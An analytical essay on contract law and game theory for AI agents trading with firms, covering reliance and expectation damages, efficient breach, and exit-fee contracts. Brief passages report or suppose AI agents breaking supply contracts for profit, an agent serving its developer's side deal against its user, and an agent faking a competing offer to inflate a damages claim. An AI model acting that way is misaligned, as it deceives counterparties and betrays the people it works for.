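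In the contest over 100, suppose the only efficient outcomes are 60–40, 40–60 and 50–50. The fallback then gives each side 40, the same as giving in, and leaves 20 unused. The 20 is left unused because, if the agents shared it, each would get 50 from a clash and only 40 from giving in, so neither would ever give in. But the fallback guarantees each side only what it would get in its worst efficient outcome. If one side could also take all 100, the guaranteed minimum would be 0, which is no better than the clash.

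Incentives are a more serious problem. Before there was a fallback, each agent locked in its demand one time in five and got 48 on average. If they kept locking in at that rate, the fallback would raise the average to 49.6, because each would get 40 instead of nothing in the one case in 25 where both lock in. But the fallback gives them a reason to lock in more often. An agent now gets 40 against a locked-in opponent whether or not it locks in too, and against a flexible opponent it gets 60 by locking in and 50 by staying flexible. Locking in is never worse and sometimes better, so both agents do it every time. Each then gets 40, which is 8 less than the average before the fallback.

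A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that might prevent this. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demand it would make if its opponent hadn't joined the scheme. The agents in the contest over 100 can meet this condition and still end up worse off, because each can lock in 60 whether or not its opponent has joined. *Foreknowledge independence* requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its opponent wouldn't join. This rules out the extra aggression, since without a fallback the agents would have locked in only one time in five. The agenda leaves open whether the second condition is necessary. The contest suggests it sometimes is, but it would be hard to check, because an opponent can read a program's code to see what it demands but not what its designer would have chosen in other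 circumstances.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes an improvement that doesn't reward aggression or require anyone to read code. Two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can announce its claim or send its navy. They agree to write down their choices instead of acting on them, and then to do whatever the agreement prescribes for that pair of choices. For example, if the first country writes "navy" and the second writes "announce", a public random draw gives the first a two-in-three chance of controlling the whole seaway and the second a one-in-three chance.

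| What the two countries choose | Payoffs in the real dispute | Payoffs if they choose on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends its navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. (The paper prints −5.5 in the last case, but its formula gives −4.) Nobody does worse in any row. The loss from a clash is smaller, but a country also gains less by sending its navy against one that only announces, in the same proportion, so the countries have no new reason to be aggressive. Observers can check afterwards that both kept to the agreement, so a court could enforce it, or the countries could keep to it to protect their reputations. The argument assumes that the countries would make the same choices on paper as in the real dispute.

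This works because control of the whole seaway is worth more in total than control of the disputed part, so the countries have a surplus to share. The contest over 100 has no such surplus, because the two sides already share everything when one gives in.

An agent may also worry that joining will make it a target. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove their result about joining by assuming that nobody treats a program worse merely because it is willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk defends a version of this assumption. If a program offers its fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder because of it, opponents that do bargain harder lose the fallback. But opponents might rely on a cruder signal, such as whether a program renegotiates at all, and demand more from every program that does. The agenda also warns that the published method invites exploitation by offering its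 fallback too freely, although making the offer conditional looks like a straightforward fix.

It may be too late to make an improvement even if everyone wants it. An agent that has irrevocably committed to taking 60 whatever happens can't add a renegotiation step later, so it needs to allow for one when it first commits.

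## How much should an agent pay those who relied on it?

Suppose the bicycle maker's agent cancels the bracket order on 20 March without a release, and the two firms can't agree on new terms. The machine shop has spent $12,000 on dies and turned down the smaller job, but it hasn't yet spent the $30,000 that the order requires for metal and labour. Someone has to decide how much the bicycle maker owes.

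*The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (Fuller and Perdue, 1936) distinguishes three purposes that such a payment can serve. *Restitution* makes the promisor hand back whatever it has gained from the promisee. The shop hasn't delivered any brackets, so restitution here is zero. *Reliance damages* leave the promisee as well off as if nobody had made the promise. The shop would then have earned $3,000 from the smaller job, and it is now $12,000 down, so it needs $15,000. *Expectation damages* leave the promisee as well off as if the promisor had kept the promise. The shop would then have earned $8,000, so it needs $20,000.

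Restitution matters more when the promisor has received something. In an example from Open Casebook's *Remedies*, a builder agrees to construct a building for $100,000 and expects to spend $90,000. The customer cancels after the builder has spent $60,000, when the unfinished building is worth $40,000 to the customer. Restitution is $40,000 and reliance damages are $60,000. Expectation damages are $70,000, the full price minus the $30,000 the builder no longer has to spend.

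Fuller and Perdue thought restitution had the strongest claim to a court's help, because one side has gained what the other lost. They thought expectation damages had the weakest, because they give the promisee "something he never had". Yet courts normally award expectation damages for broken business agreements, which Fuller and Perdue explained by the difficulty of proving reliance. A doctor who charges for a missed appointment may have lost that much, because she may have turned away another patient who would have paid the same. Likewise, if the shop's smaller job had also been worth $8,000, reliance damages would have been $20,000 too. Businesses would also hesitate to act on promises if they had to document everything they had spent or given up, so Fuller and Perdue concluded that to encourage reliance, "we must therefore dispense with its proof".

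### How damages change what people do

The size of the payment also affects how the parties behave before anything goes wrong. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law*, studies whether damages lead the promisor to perform when it should and the promisee to spend the right amount on preparation. An invented example, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, shows why achieving both is hard.

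A supplier promises a machine to a buyer, who will pay 8 on delivery. The machine is worth 10 to the buyer, or 16 if the buyer first spends 4 on training its staff. The buyer must decide whether to train them before anyone knows what the machine will cost to make. The cost will be 5 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4.

The supplier should make the machine only if it costs 5, because the machine is never worth 20. Without training, the two firms can expect a total gain of 0.6 × (10 − 5) = 3. With training, they can expect 0.6 × (16 − 5) − 4 = 2.6. Training adds 6 to the machine's value, but only if the machine arrives, so it adds 3.6 on average. Since training costs 4, the buyer shouldn't train its staff.

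Suppose it does so anyway and the supplier owes expectation damages. The buyer would have gained 16 − 8 = 8 from delivery, so damages are 8. If the machine costs c to make, the supplier loses c − 8 by delivering and 8 by paying damages. So it delivers whenever c is below 16, the machine's value to the buyer. Nobody has to check the supplier's costs, because the supplier does the comparison itself.

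But a buyer that trains its staff now gains 8 whether or not the machine arrives. It keeps 4 after paying for the training, compared with 2 if it doesn't train, so it trains them. The total gain then falls from 3 to 2.6, and on average the supplier loses 1.4 on the deal. If the supplier foresees this, it will ask for a higher price or refuse to sign.

Reliance damages would be 4, the cost of the training. If the machine turns out to cost 14, the supplier would lose 6 by delivering it and only 4 by paying damages, so it wouldn't deliver, even though the machine is worth 16. Reliance damages also don't discourage the training, because the buyer gets its money back if the machine never comes. Shavell points out that they can encourage even more spending than expectation damages do, because a buyer that spends more raises the damages, which makes breach less likely.

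A better rule for this deal is to fix damages at 2, the amount an untrained buyer would have gained from delivery, whatever the buyer spends. The buyer now loses its training costs if the machine doesn't arrive, so training leaves it with 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 − 4 = 1.6 on average, compared with 2 without training. So it doesn't train, and the supplier delivers whenever the machine costs less than 10.

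| Damages for non-delivery | Buyer's expected gain without training | Buyer's expected gain with training | Total gain after the buyer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Reliance damages | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Expectation damages | 2 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Fixed at 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 3 |

Requiring no damages does equally well here only because the cost is never between 8 and 10. If the machine cost 9 to make, a supplier that owed no damages would refuse to supply it for 8, even though it is worth 10.

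Shavell credits this solution to Robert Cooter. The right figure is hard to find. If the chance of a low cost were above two-thirds, training would be worthwhile and damages should be 8. A court would have to know that chance and the value of every possible level of preparation. The two firms are more likely to know both, which is one reason to set the damages in the agreement.

Rogerson (1984), in *Efficient Reliance and Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, found that promisees also spend too much when the parties can bargain after a breach. He ranked an order to perform as the best remedy, then expectation damages, then reliance damages.

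Shavell argues that both sides would choose expectation damages over reliance damages when they sign, although expectation damages may seem to favour the promisee. In his example, a contract with reliance damages and a price of 50 gives the buyer an expected gain of 13.5 and the seller 5.5. With expectation damages, the buyer pays 75 because the seller is more likely to deliver, and the expected gains rise to 20 for the buyer and 19 for the seller.

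*Expectation Damages and the Theory of Overreliance* (Eisenberg and McDonnell, 2002) accepts that expectation damages can encourage excessive preparation but argues that this rarely matters. Most spending on a contract is necessary to fulfill it. A seller who has promised 40,000 apples has to buy them, and the machine shop can't make brackets without dies. The problem arises mainly with optional spending, such as the advertising a promoter buys before a concert.

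They also assume that serious breaches are unusual. If the supplier failed to deliver only 5% of the time, training that added 6 to the machine's value would be wasteful only if it cost between 5.7 and 6. Serious breaches may be more common among AI agents. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, agents broke supply contracts for extra profit in 16% to 90% of episodes, although instructions or incentives to comply cut this to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

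### Limiting the loss

Once the bicycle maker has cancelled, the shop shouldn't spend $30,000 making brackets that nobody wants and then add the cost to its claim. Courts expect a promisee to take reasonable steps to limit its loss, a duty lawyers call mitigation. Friedmann's *Economic Aspects of Damages and Specific Performance Compared* describes a buyer whose seller refuses to deliver goods priced at $100. If the buyer could reasonably have bought the same goods for $120 soon afterwards but waits two months and pays $150, it can recover only $20.

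If the shop could fill its empty weeks with another job that earns $4,000, the bicycle maker would owe $16,000 instead of $20,000, even if the shop didn't take the job. Without this rule, the shop would have no financial reason to look for other work, because the bicycle maker would cover whatever the shop failed to earn.

A promisee may search too little for a replacement deal even when it can keep whatever it earns from one. Zhang's *Dynamic Contract Breach* (2008) shows that this happens whenever a seller has to share the gains from a replacement sale with the new buyer. Suppose the shop would have to spend $1,500 to find a job that creates $2,000 of value, half of it for the new customer. The search would produce a net gain of $500 overall, but the shop would lose $500 by making it.

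In *The Divergence of Contract and Promise*, Shiffrin argues that the law puts this work on the wrong party, because morally the person who broke the promise should normally look for a replacement. AI agents might make this practical. The bicycle maker's agent could contact hundreds of firms and send the shop a list of suitable jobs along with the cancellation. It would have good reason to, since every $1,000 the shop earned from those jobs would reduce the bicycle maker's bill by $1,000. The shop should still be free to reject work that is unsuitable or comes from a customer it doesn't trust.

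### Is it enough to pay?

If the bicycle maker had cancelled on 5 March, it could have paid for the shop's $5,000 loss out of its $6,000 saving and kept $1,000. By 20 March, expectation damages would be $20,000, so a selfish agent would keep the order. On both dates, expectation damages lead a selfish agent to the choice that is better for the two firms together.

Economists call a cancellation like the one on 5 March an *efficient breach*. *Efficient Breach* (Klass, 2014) describes the simplest version of the theory, in which a contract obliges a party either to perform or to pay damages, with no legal preference between the two. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made the point more bluntly in 1897, when he wrote that a duty to keep a contract means only "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it".

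Shavell denies that breaking a contract and paying damages is generally immoral. Suppose a carpenter promises to make a desk worth $1,000 to the customer, and the contract doesn't cover what happens if the work becomes very expensive. Shavell argues that if the two had written a complete contract, it would have excused the carpenter whenever the desk cost more than $1,000 to make. A carpenter who pays damages in that case does what both would have wanted. Shavell adds that the breach would be immoral if damages were so low that the carpenter could profit by refusing to make a desk that cost only $500.

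Friedmann replies that the promisee has a right to performance, and that a court that awards money instead makes a "forced sale" of that right. Shiffrin argues that someone who pays the financial equivalent hasn't kept the promise unless the promisee agrees to accept the money. She makes an exception when performance has become impossible or very difficult. Her larger worry is that a law that treats breach as an acceptable choice may make it harder to sustain a culture in which people keep their word. *The Convergence of Contract and Promise*, a reply to Shiffrin, disputes her claims that expectation damages and the duty to limit losses depart from the morality of promising.

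In many commercial cases, the two sides of this dispute would reach the same outcome but divide the money differently. If the shop could insist on the order, the bicycle maker could offer to buy a release on 5 March. The shop would accept anything above $5,000, and the bicycle maker would pay anything below $6,000. The shop would take the smaller job either way, but under a negotiated release the firms would share the $1,000 gain. Under the simple theory, the firm that broke its promise keeps the whole gain. Klass reports this as one of the critics' complaints.

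The simple theory also works only if the promisor knows how much harm it will cause and pays for all of it. Klass notes that a party rarely knows what its breach will cost the other side. Victims may fail to prove their full loss, and some never sue because suing is expensive. If the shop had to spend $8,000 on a lawsuit to collect $20,000, it would be left with $12,000, so it would be better off settling for $12,500. The bicycle maker's agent might anticipate this and leave even when leaving does more harm than good.

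This is a good reason for an agent to ask for a release before it leaves, since it may learn about costs it didn't know of. The shop might exaggerate those costs or demand most of the saving, so if it had an absolute veto, it could block a sensible change. Letting an agent pay and leave after a refusal is reasonable in ordinary trade, provided the promisee gets the full amount without having to sue.

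Some breaches deserve harsher treatment because they don't save anything. If the shop delivers good brackets and the bicycle maker refuses to pay, the refusal doesn't free the metal or the labour for a better use. According to Klass, even Richard Posner, the judge who did much to popularise efficient breach, thought courts might as well "throw the book at" a party that merely exploits the other side's vulnerability. Ordinary damages may not deter an agent that can try this on many firms. If it cheats four shops out of $20,000 each and only one sues, it pays back $20,000 and keeps $60,000.

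### Promises outside a contract

An agent may also owe money for a promise that never became part of a contract. William Drennan had used Star Paving's bid but hadn't yet accepted it when the company withdrew, so they had no contract for the paving. A court still held Star Paving to its price, under a doctrine called *promissory estoppel*.

The same thing could happen with the coating firm. Suppose the bicycle maker's agent writes, "We will send you 10,000 brackets in June, so please have a larger oven ready." The two companies haven't agreed on a price, and the coating firm hasn't promised anything in return. The coating firm buys a $10,000 oven, and then the bicycle maker sends the brackets elsewhere. A court could find that the agent's message was a promise and that the bicycle maker should have expected the firm to act on it. The agent could have avoided this by writing that the work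 wasn't certain yet.

It is less clear how much the bicycle maker should pay. Fuller and Perdue recount a debate among American lawyers in the 1920s about an uncle who promises his nephew Johnny $1,000 to buy a car. Johnny buys one for $500, and the uncle refuses to pay. Samuel Williston, who was drafting the rule, thought the uncle should pay the full $1,000 if Johnny had acted as his uncle expected. Another lawyer, Coudert, asked why Johnny should get the car and $500 more.

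Fuller and Perdue doubted that the usual reasons for expectation damages apply to such promises. Those damages spare a business from proving its reliance, but Johnny has to prove his before he can recover anything. Society also has less reason to encourage reliance on promised gifts than on business deals. A later version of the Restatement lets courts limit the remedy as justice requires. Reliance damages seem fairer for the coating firm, partly because nobody can calculate its profit without a price. If it could resell the oven for $7,000, it would recover $3,000 in damages.

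The amount can also depend on what would have happened without the promise. Drennan's $3,817 gave him the benefit of Star Paving's price. Without Star Paving's bid, he would have used a higher paving price and raised his own bid to match. If he would still have won the school job, reliance damages would also have been $3,817, because the school would have paid the higher price. But if the higher bid would have lost him the job, relying on Star Paving might have left him no worse off, as long as he still made a profit on the school.

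### Proving the loss

An AI agent's claims can be unreliable even if it keeps a detailed record of what it spent and when. The bicycle maker can check the shop's $12,000 invoice for dies with the toolmaker, but it can't easily check whether the smaller job was real. The shop could have used a second agent to send itself an attractive offer and then rejected it. Such an offer would cost almost nothing to fake and could add thousands of dollars to a claim for reliance damages.

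Expectation damages depend on what the shop would have spent to finish the order, not on the job it rejected. If the shop claims that the metal and labour would have cost $20,000 instead of $30,000, the damages rise from $20,000 to $30,000. If the shop got a quote for the metal before the dispute, that would be better evidence than an estimate its agent wrote afterwards.

Courts have another way to limit surprising claims. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854 that Friedmann describes, carriers were late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to its makers. The mill stood idle, but its owner couldn't recover the lost profits because nobody had told the carriers how important prompt delivery was. Shavell argues that this rule encourages buyers with an unusual amount at stake to say so when they make the contract.

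Agents could also report large expenses before incurring them. On 10 March the shop's agent might write that the shop was about to spend $12,000 on dies and turn down another job, and the contract could exclude from compensation any large expense that hadn't been reported. The bicycle maker's agent would then know on 20 March roughly what leaving would cost. It could also object in time if the shop planned to spend too much. But such a message would also reveal how vulnerable the shop is. If the bicycle maker could leave without paying, its agent would know that the shop might accept $3.01 a bracket.

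### Losses that money can't repair

Money doesn't compensate well for some broken promises. Friedmann discusses a case in which a contractor agreed to build a swimming pool with a diving area 7 feet 6 inches deep but made it only 6 feet deep. The pool was still safe for diving and worth as much as the one the owner had ordered. The House of Lords awarded him £2,500 for the loss of enjoyment. A court can't tell whether that was the right amount without relying on the owner's word about how much the extra depth meant to him. Ordering the contractor to rebuild the pool would have given the owner what he wanted, but it would have been extremely expensive.

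Shavell gives the example of a photographer who fails to appear at a wedding. A refund wouldn't let the couple hold the wedding again. If an agent manages the photographer's calendar and finds a better-paid booking for the same day, expectation damages give it little guidance on whether to cancel, because neither the agent nor a court can reliably price the missing photographs. An agent should therefore be allowed to pay and leave only when the other side can replace what it would lose. The photographer's agent should need the couple's consent to cancel, which it might get by finding another photographer whose work they like.

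### Who pays the bill

An agent may own nothing, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that it may also have no stable reputation to protect. The promisee therefore needs a person or company to collect from. In the bracket deal, that should normally be the bicycle maker, because it chose the agent, gave it authority to order and would have kept the profit.

The bicycle maker may feel that the agent's developer should pay instead. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that agents may go beyond what their users want, and describes one that finds an item for $425 but buys it elsewhere for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the second seller. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty. If the bicycle maker's agent dropped the shop for a similar reason, the developer would deserve much of the blame. But the shop can't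 see how the agent made its decision or what the bicycle maker's contract with the developer requires, so it should be able to collect from the bicycle maker, which can then try to recover the money from the developer.

The principal might also be bankrupt or impossible to find, so the promisee may want someone to set money aside in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each part of the system that might fail. Then, if the payments an agent ordered don't match the payment service's statements, that could trigger a refund from reserved funds. They also mention deposits and insurance, but note that these help only if they cover the event, the parties have agreed what evidence proves a claim, and the money is available.

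Insurance can make the bicycle maker less careful about how its agent behaves. An insurer could counter this by making the bicycle maker pay the first few thousand dollars of every claim and by raising its premium after each breach. A deposit keeps the bicycle maker's own money at risk, but it has to grow as the shop's potential loss grows. On 5 March, $5,000 would be enough to cover expectation damages. By 20 March the shop would need $20,000, and once it had made the brackets it would need the full $50,000 if nobody else wanted them.

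## Can the price of backing out be agreed in advance?

The two firms could agree in advance on an exit fee, such as $15,000 for the bicycle maker, instead of leaving a court to work out damages after a breach.

*Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposed that software agents agree in advance on the price of backing out. Agents built to cooperate could already drop their contracts. In an early system called the contract net, an agent that had handed out a task could cancel it with a message, even if the other agent had done part of the work. This was acceptable because the other agent had no interests of its own to protect. Designers of self-interested agents usually made contracts binding instead.

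A leveled commitment contract sets a task, a price and an exit fee for each side. Either side can pay its fee and leave for any reason, and then neither owes the other anything more. A fee of zero lets a party leave at will, while a high enough fee binds it completely. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) reports that Mitsubishi used such contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

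### Fees instead of lists of exceptions

The two firms could also list the events that end the order, such as the bankruptcy of the bicycle maker's largest retailer. Sandholm and Lesser doubted that agents could do this well, partly because nobody can foresee every event, a point Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also make. The list also grows quickly if events matter in combination. Ten events that may or may not happen can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million.

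Some events are also visible to only one side, which could misreport them. With an exit fee, nobody needs to check what happened, because the bicycle maker pays the same amount whatever its reason for leaving.

Sandholm and Lesser accept that a full list would work better in theory if the parties knew every possible event and could both observe it. Current agents make little use of such lists. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, agents negotiated supply contracts in which prices could change and goods could spoil or get lost, but they didn't add clauses for such events unless the researchers prompted them to. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. Agreeing on two exit fees should be easier for such agents than anticipating every way a delivery can fail.

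### A deal that needs an exit

Sandholm and Lesser give an example in which exit fees make a deal possible. A buyer (the paper's "contractor") wants a task done, and a supplier (the "contractee") can do it. The buyer will later get an offer from another supplier at a price between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely. The supplier will get an offer from another buyer between 0 and 110. Each side wants only one deal.

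If they wait for these offers, the buyer will pay 50 on average and the supplier will earn 55. The buyer would therefore accept a binding price of at most 50, and the supplier would want at least 55, so they can't agree on one.

Now suppose they set a price of 52.5, with an exit fee of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the supplier. Each side learns its own outside offer but not the other's. The supplier then announces whether it is leaving, and the buyer decides after that.

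We can work backwards from the buyer's decision. If the supplier has left, the buyer is already free and collects 20. If the supplier has stayed, the buyer leaves only if its new price plus the fee of 30 is less than 52.5, which means a new price below 22.5. The probability of that is 22.5%.

A supplier with an outside offer of *b* gets *b* − 20 if it leaves. If it stays, it has a 22.5% chance of getting *b* + 30, because the buyer pays to leave, and a 77.5% chance of getting 52.5. It therefore leaves if

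*b* − 20 > 0.225(*b* + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

which is true when *b* is above about 87.0.

| What happens | Chance | Buyer's average cost | Supplier's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier leaves | 21% | 50 − 20 = 30 | 98.5 − 20 = 78.5 |
| Buyer leaves | 18% | 11.25 + 30 = 41.25 | 43.5 + 30 = 73.5 |
| Neither leaves | 61% | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Overall | 100% | 45.8 | 61.7 |

Compared with making no deal, the buyer saves 4.2 on average and the supplier earns 6.7 more. The fees don't have to be exact. At the same price, both sides still benefit if only the buyer can leave and the fee is between 2.5 and about 30, or if only the supplier can leave and the fee is between 2.5 and about 34.

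Exit fees can also improve a deal that would work without them. Sandholm and Lesser prove that for any binding contract, some contract with exit fees gives both sides more on average, as long as either the buyer might find a price below the supplier's average outside offer or the supplier might get an offer above the buyer's average outside price. The proof also requires a limit on how good the other side's outside offers can be, so that a large enough fee will keep that side from leaving.

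The proof shows how to build the better contract. Suppose the supplier's outside offers range only from 0 to 80, with an average of 40, and the two sides have a binding contract at 45. They could instead let only the buyer leave, for a fee equal to the price minus 40. The buyer then leaves whenever it finds a price below 40, which happens 40% of the time, at an average price of 20. The supplier loses nothing on average, because its average outside offer plus the fee equals the contract price. Each exit saves the two sides 20 on average, so the right to leave is worth an average of 8 per contract, which they can share by raising the price. With a price of 49 and a fee of 9, the supplier gets an average of 49 instead of 45, and the buyer pays an average of 41 instead of 45. The fee works like expectation damages that the parties have estimated in advance.

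### Waiting for the other side to leave

In the example where the buyer's fee is 30 and the supplier's is 20, a supplier that ignored the chance that the buyer might leave would accept any outside offer above 72.5, the price plus its own fee. It actually leaves only for an offer above 87, because if the buyer leaves first, the supplier is free without paying 20 and also collects 30. If the price is *P*, the supplier's fee is *F*, the buyer's fee is *G* and the buyer's chance of leaving is *q*, the supplier leaves for an offer above *P* + (*F* + *qG*)/(1 − *q*).

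This reluctance can preserve a contract that both sides would be better off without. Suppose the supplier has an offer of 80 and the buyer has found a price of 30. If the supplier left, it would get 60 after its fee instead of 52.5, and the buyer would pay 10 instead of 52.5. But the supplier can't see the buyer's offer and expects to get 65.4 on average by waiting, so it stays. The buyer stays too, because 30 plus its fee of 30 is more than 52.5. Agents as calculating as those in Yao and colleagues' games would probably wait too. They could still cancel by agreement once both had declined to pay, but an agent that expected this would have even less reason to pay its fee.

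The amount of waiting depends on the procedure for leaving. The supplier is most reluctant if it has to announce its decision first. The two sides could instead announce at the same time, with a rule that either both pay or neither pays if both leave. If the buyer's chance of leaving stayed at 22.5%, the supplier's threshold would fall from 87.0 to 78.3 when both pay and to 81.2 when neither pays. (Sandholm and Lesser say that agents are least reluctant when neither pays, but their own formulas give that result only for the side with the higher fee.)

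These differences disappear if the parties choose the best price and fees for each procedure. Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, proved that every procedure then produces the same total gain on average. The parties can divide this gain however they like, as long as each benefits. Sandholm and Lesser advise them to bargain over the price first and then fit the fees to it, because fixing the fees first can reduce the total gain.

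The result holds only if both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they value an even chance of $100 at $50. Many small firms aren't, since a loss of $20,000 could put them out of business. For such firms, the choice of procedure can change how much the contract is worth.

When the totals are equal, Sandholm and Lesser give practical reasons for having the sides announce in turn. The second side doesn't have to predict anything, and the first can work out what the second will do. If the sides announce together, there may be several stable outcomes, and each side would like to see the other's decision before revealing its own. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that the sides exchange encrypted decisions and send the keys only after both messages have arrived. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) provides methods for computing when each side will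 back out and which price and fees are best, including for contracts among more than two agents.

In the example, fees of 30 and 20 are too high. The table compares them with two alternatives at the same price, with the supplier still announcing first.

| Buyer's fee | Supplier's fee | Buyer leaves below | Supplier leaves above | Total gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 22.5 | 87.0 | 10.9 |
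| 0 | 0 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 11.3 |
| 19.2 | 3.1 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 13.5 |

The last row has the best possible fees. Someone who could see both offers and ended the deal whenever the supplier's was higher would achieve 15.2. Free exit does better than fees of 30 and 20, but nobody in this example has spent money in reliance on the deal, so the result does little to undermine the case for exit fees.

### When the other side has already spent money

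Backing out can cost the other party more than it gains the party that leaves, even if neither has invested anything. Suppose the supplier leaves for an offer of 90 and the lowest price the buyer can then find is 95. After the fee, the supplier is 17.5 better off and the buyer is 22.5 worse off.

The harm is likely to be greater if the supplier has given something up. Sandholm and Lesser consider a supplier that has to turn down a firm offer before the buyer learns what others will charge. If the buyer then leaves, the supplier gets the exit fee and whatever fallback it still has. An exit leaves the two sides better off in total only if the supplier's fallback is worth more than the price the buyer pays elsewhere. They prove that if the fallback is no higher than the average price the buyer pays elsewhere when it leaves, exit fees can't improve on a binding contract or make an otherwise impossible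 deal possible.

Suppliers that invest in one customer's order often end up with the poor fallback this result requires, so its scope may be wider than Sandholm and Lesser thought. On 5 March, cancelling would save the machine shop $42,000 in costs and let it earn $3,000 from the smaller job, so cancelling is worth $45,000 to the shop. By 20 March, it has bought the dies and lost the smaller job, and cancelling would save only the $30,000 for metal and labour. The bicycle maker's quote of $44,000 is low enough to justify cancelling on 5 March but not on 20 March. After 10 March, a right to cancel is useful only if somebody might sell the brackets for less than $3 each, or if the bicycle maker might not need them at all.

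A party that relies on a deal can also misjudge how likely the other side is to leave. In another of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a supplier turns down a guaranteed 55 for a contract at 60, which the buyer can leave for a fee of 10. If the buyer leaves, the supplier gets only the fee. The supplier expects other suppliers to charge the buyer between 50 and 150, so it thinks the buyer will never leave. They actually charge between 0 and 100, and the buyer leaves half the time. The supplier earns 35 on average, 20 less than the offer it turned down, while the buyer saves only 2.5 compared with having no contract. A fee of 60 would have protected the supplier whether or not its forecast was right. A supplier should therefore base the fee on what it would lose if the buyer left, even if that seems unlikely.

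Low fees also let an agent promise the same job to several suppliers and then withdraw from all but one. Sandholm and Lesser count this as an advantage, because the agent doesn't have to wait for one supplier's answer before asking the next. Withdrawing within the hour does little harm. But if three machine shops have each bought $12,000 of dies, an exit fee of $5,000 leaves two of them each at least $7,000 out of pocket.

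### Fees that rise as the work proceeds

A fixed fee of $15,000 would be too high at the start of the bracket order and too low later. On 5 March the bicycle maker wouldn't pay $15,000 to save $6,000, so the two firms would miss a joint gain of $1,000. If the bicycle maker found a supplier charging $3.40 a bracket on 20 March, it would save $16,000, pay the fee and come out $1,000 ahead. Even with the fee, the shop would be $5,000 worse off than if the order had gone ahead.

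Even this fee would give the shop some protection against hold-up. If the bicycle maker had an outside quote of $44,000, leaving would cost it $59,000 in all, so the shop could safely refuse a demand to lower its price to $3.01 a bracket.

A better fee would grow with the shop's potential loss, from $5,000 before 10 March to $20,000 afterwards. Once the shop starts buying metal, the fee would rise by a dollar for each dollar it spends on metal and labour. The bicycle maker would then have a good reason to look for cheaper suppliers before 10 March, when backing out would do little damage.

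Zhang uses similar reasoning to explain why hotels often charge more for late cancellations. In the model, a seller invests in two stages, and the buyer can leave after each. The seller may find another customer after an early cancellation but not after a late one. Zhang shows that the late fee should be higher than the early one, and that the gap should widen as the chance of finding another customer rises.

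For example, suppose a hotel makes $160 on a room and can't fill it after a late cancellation, so it loses $160 in any season. If the guest cancels early in high season, the hotel has a 90% chance of reselling the room and expects to lose $16. In low season, the chance is 20% and the expected loss from an early cancellation is $128. The high-season guest gets a much larger discount for cancelling early because the hotel is more likely to resell the room.

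Like Cooter's fixed damages, Zhang's recommended fees are based on the efficient level of investment, so the seller can't raise them by overspending. In the model, these fees lead to efficient decisions even if the parties can renegotiate after each new offer, as long as the seller gets the whole gain from any replacement sale.

Sandholm and Lesser also wanted rising fees to stop agents from leaving and rejoining deals indefinitely. This could happen because one agent's exit can give a second agent a reason to leave a different contract, which may affect a third. Low fees at first would let agents try out combinations of contracts, and higher fees later would make them settle. The increases should depend at least partly on real time, because measuring time only from when each contract was made doesn't rule out endless loops among short-sighted agents. Sandholm and Lesser left open how fast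 the fees should rise.

For the bracket order, the firms would also have to decide what triggers each fee increase. If the fee rises on a fixed date but the shop buys its dies two weeks late, the bicycle maker may pay for a loss that hasn't happened. If the fee rises whenever the shop spends money, the shop can raise it by buying everything early. The contract could set an earliest date for each large purchase and raise the fee only once the shop has made that purchase. This would require some checking, but a dated invoice is much easier to verify than the bicycle maker's reasons for leaving.

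### Who sets the fee

Companies have long negotiated exit fees in mergers. *Optimal Selling Mechanisms With Endogenous Seller Outside Offers* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found termination fees in about 74% of mergers and acquisitions announced from 2001 to 2007, typically worth 2% to 4% of the deal. LinkedIn would have owed Microsoft $725 million if it had left their deal for an offer from Salesforce. Che and colleagues point out that a very high fee commits the seller completely, while a very low one makes the first buyer less willing to pay.

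Large companies can usually bargain over such terms, but a small supplier may have to accept whatever a big customer's agent proposes. *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard* (Bozzoli and Pommey, 2026) studies a project owner who writes the whole contract. Like Fudenberg and Tirole's employer, she can't see her worker's effort and so pays more for success. After the worker has made the effort, the owner privately learns what she could do instead of finishing the project.

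The owner's right to cancel a project makes it more expensive to motivate the worker. If the project has only a 50% chance of going ahead, the bonus for success has to be twice as large to make the worker's effort worthwhile. But a larger bonus gives the owner more to save by cancelling. A cancellation fee equal to the worker's expected pay would solve this, because the owner would expect to pay the same either way and would cancel only for something worth more than the project.

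The owner could choose that fee, but it wouldn't maximize her profit. Bozzoli and Pommey find that she makes low-value projects too hard to cancel and high-value ones too easy, sometimes charging herself no fee. A mandatory minimum fee can correct the problem for high-value projects but has no effect on low-value ones. A marketplace for AI agents could set such a minimum, which would help suppliers that lack the power to negotiate their own.

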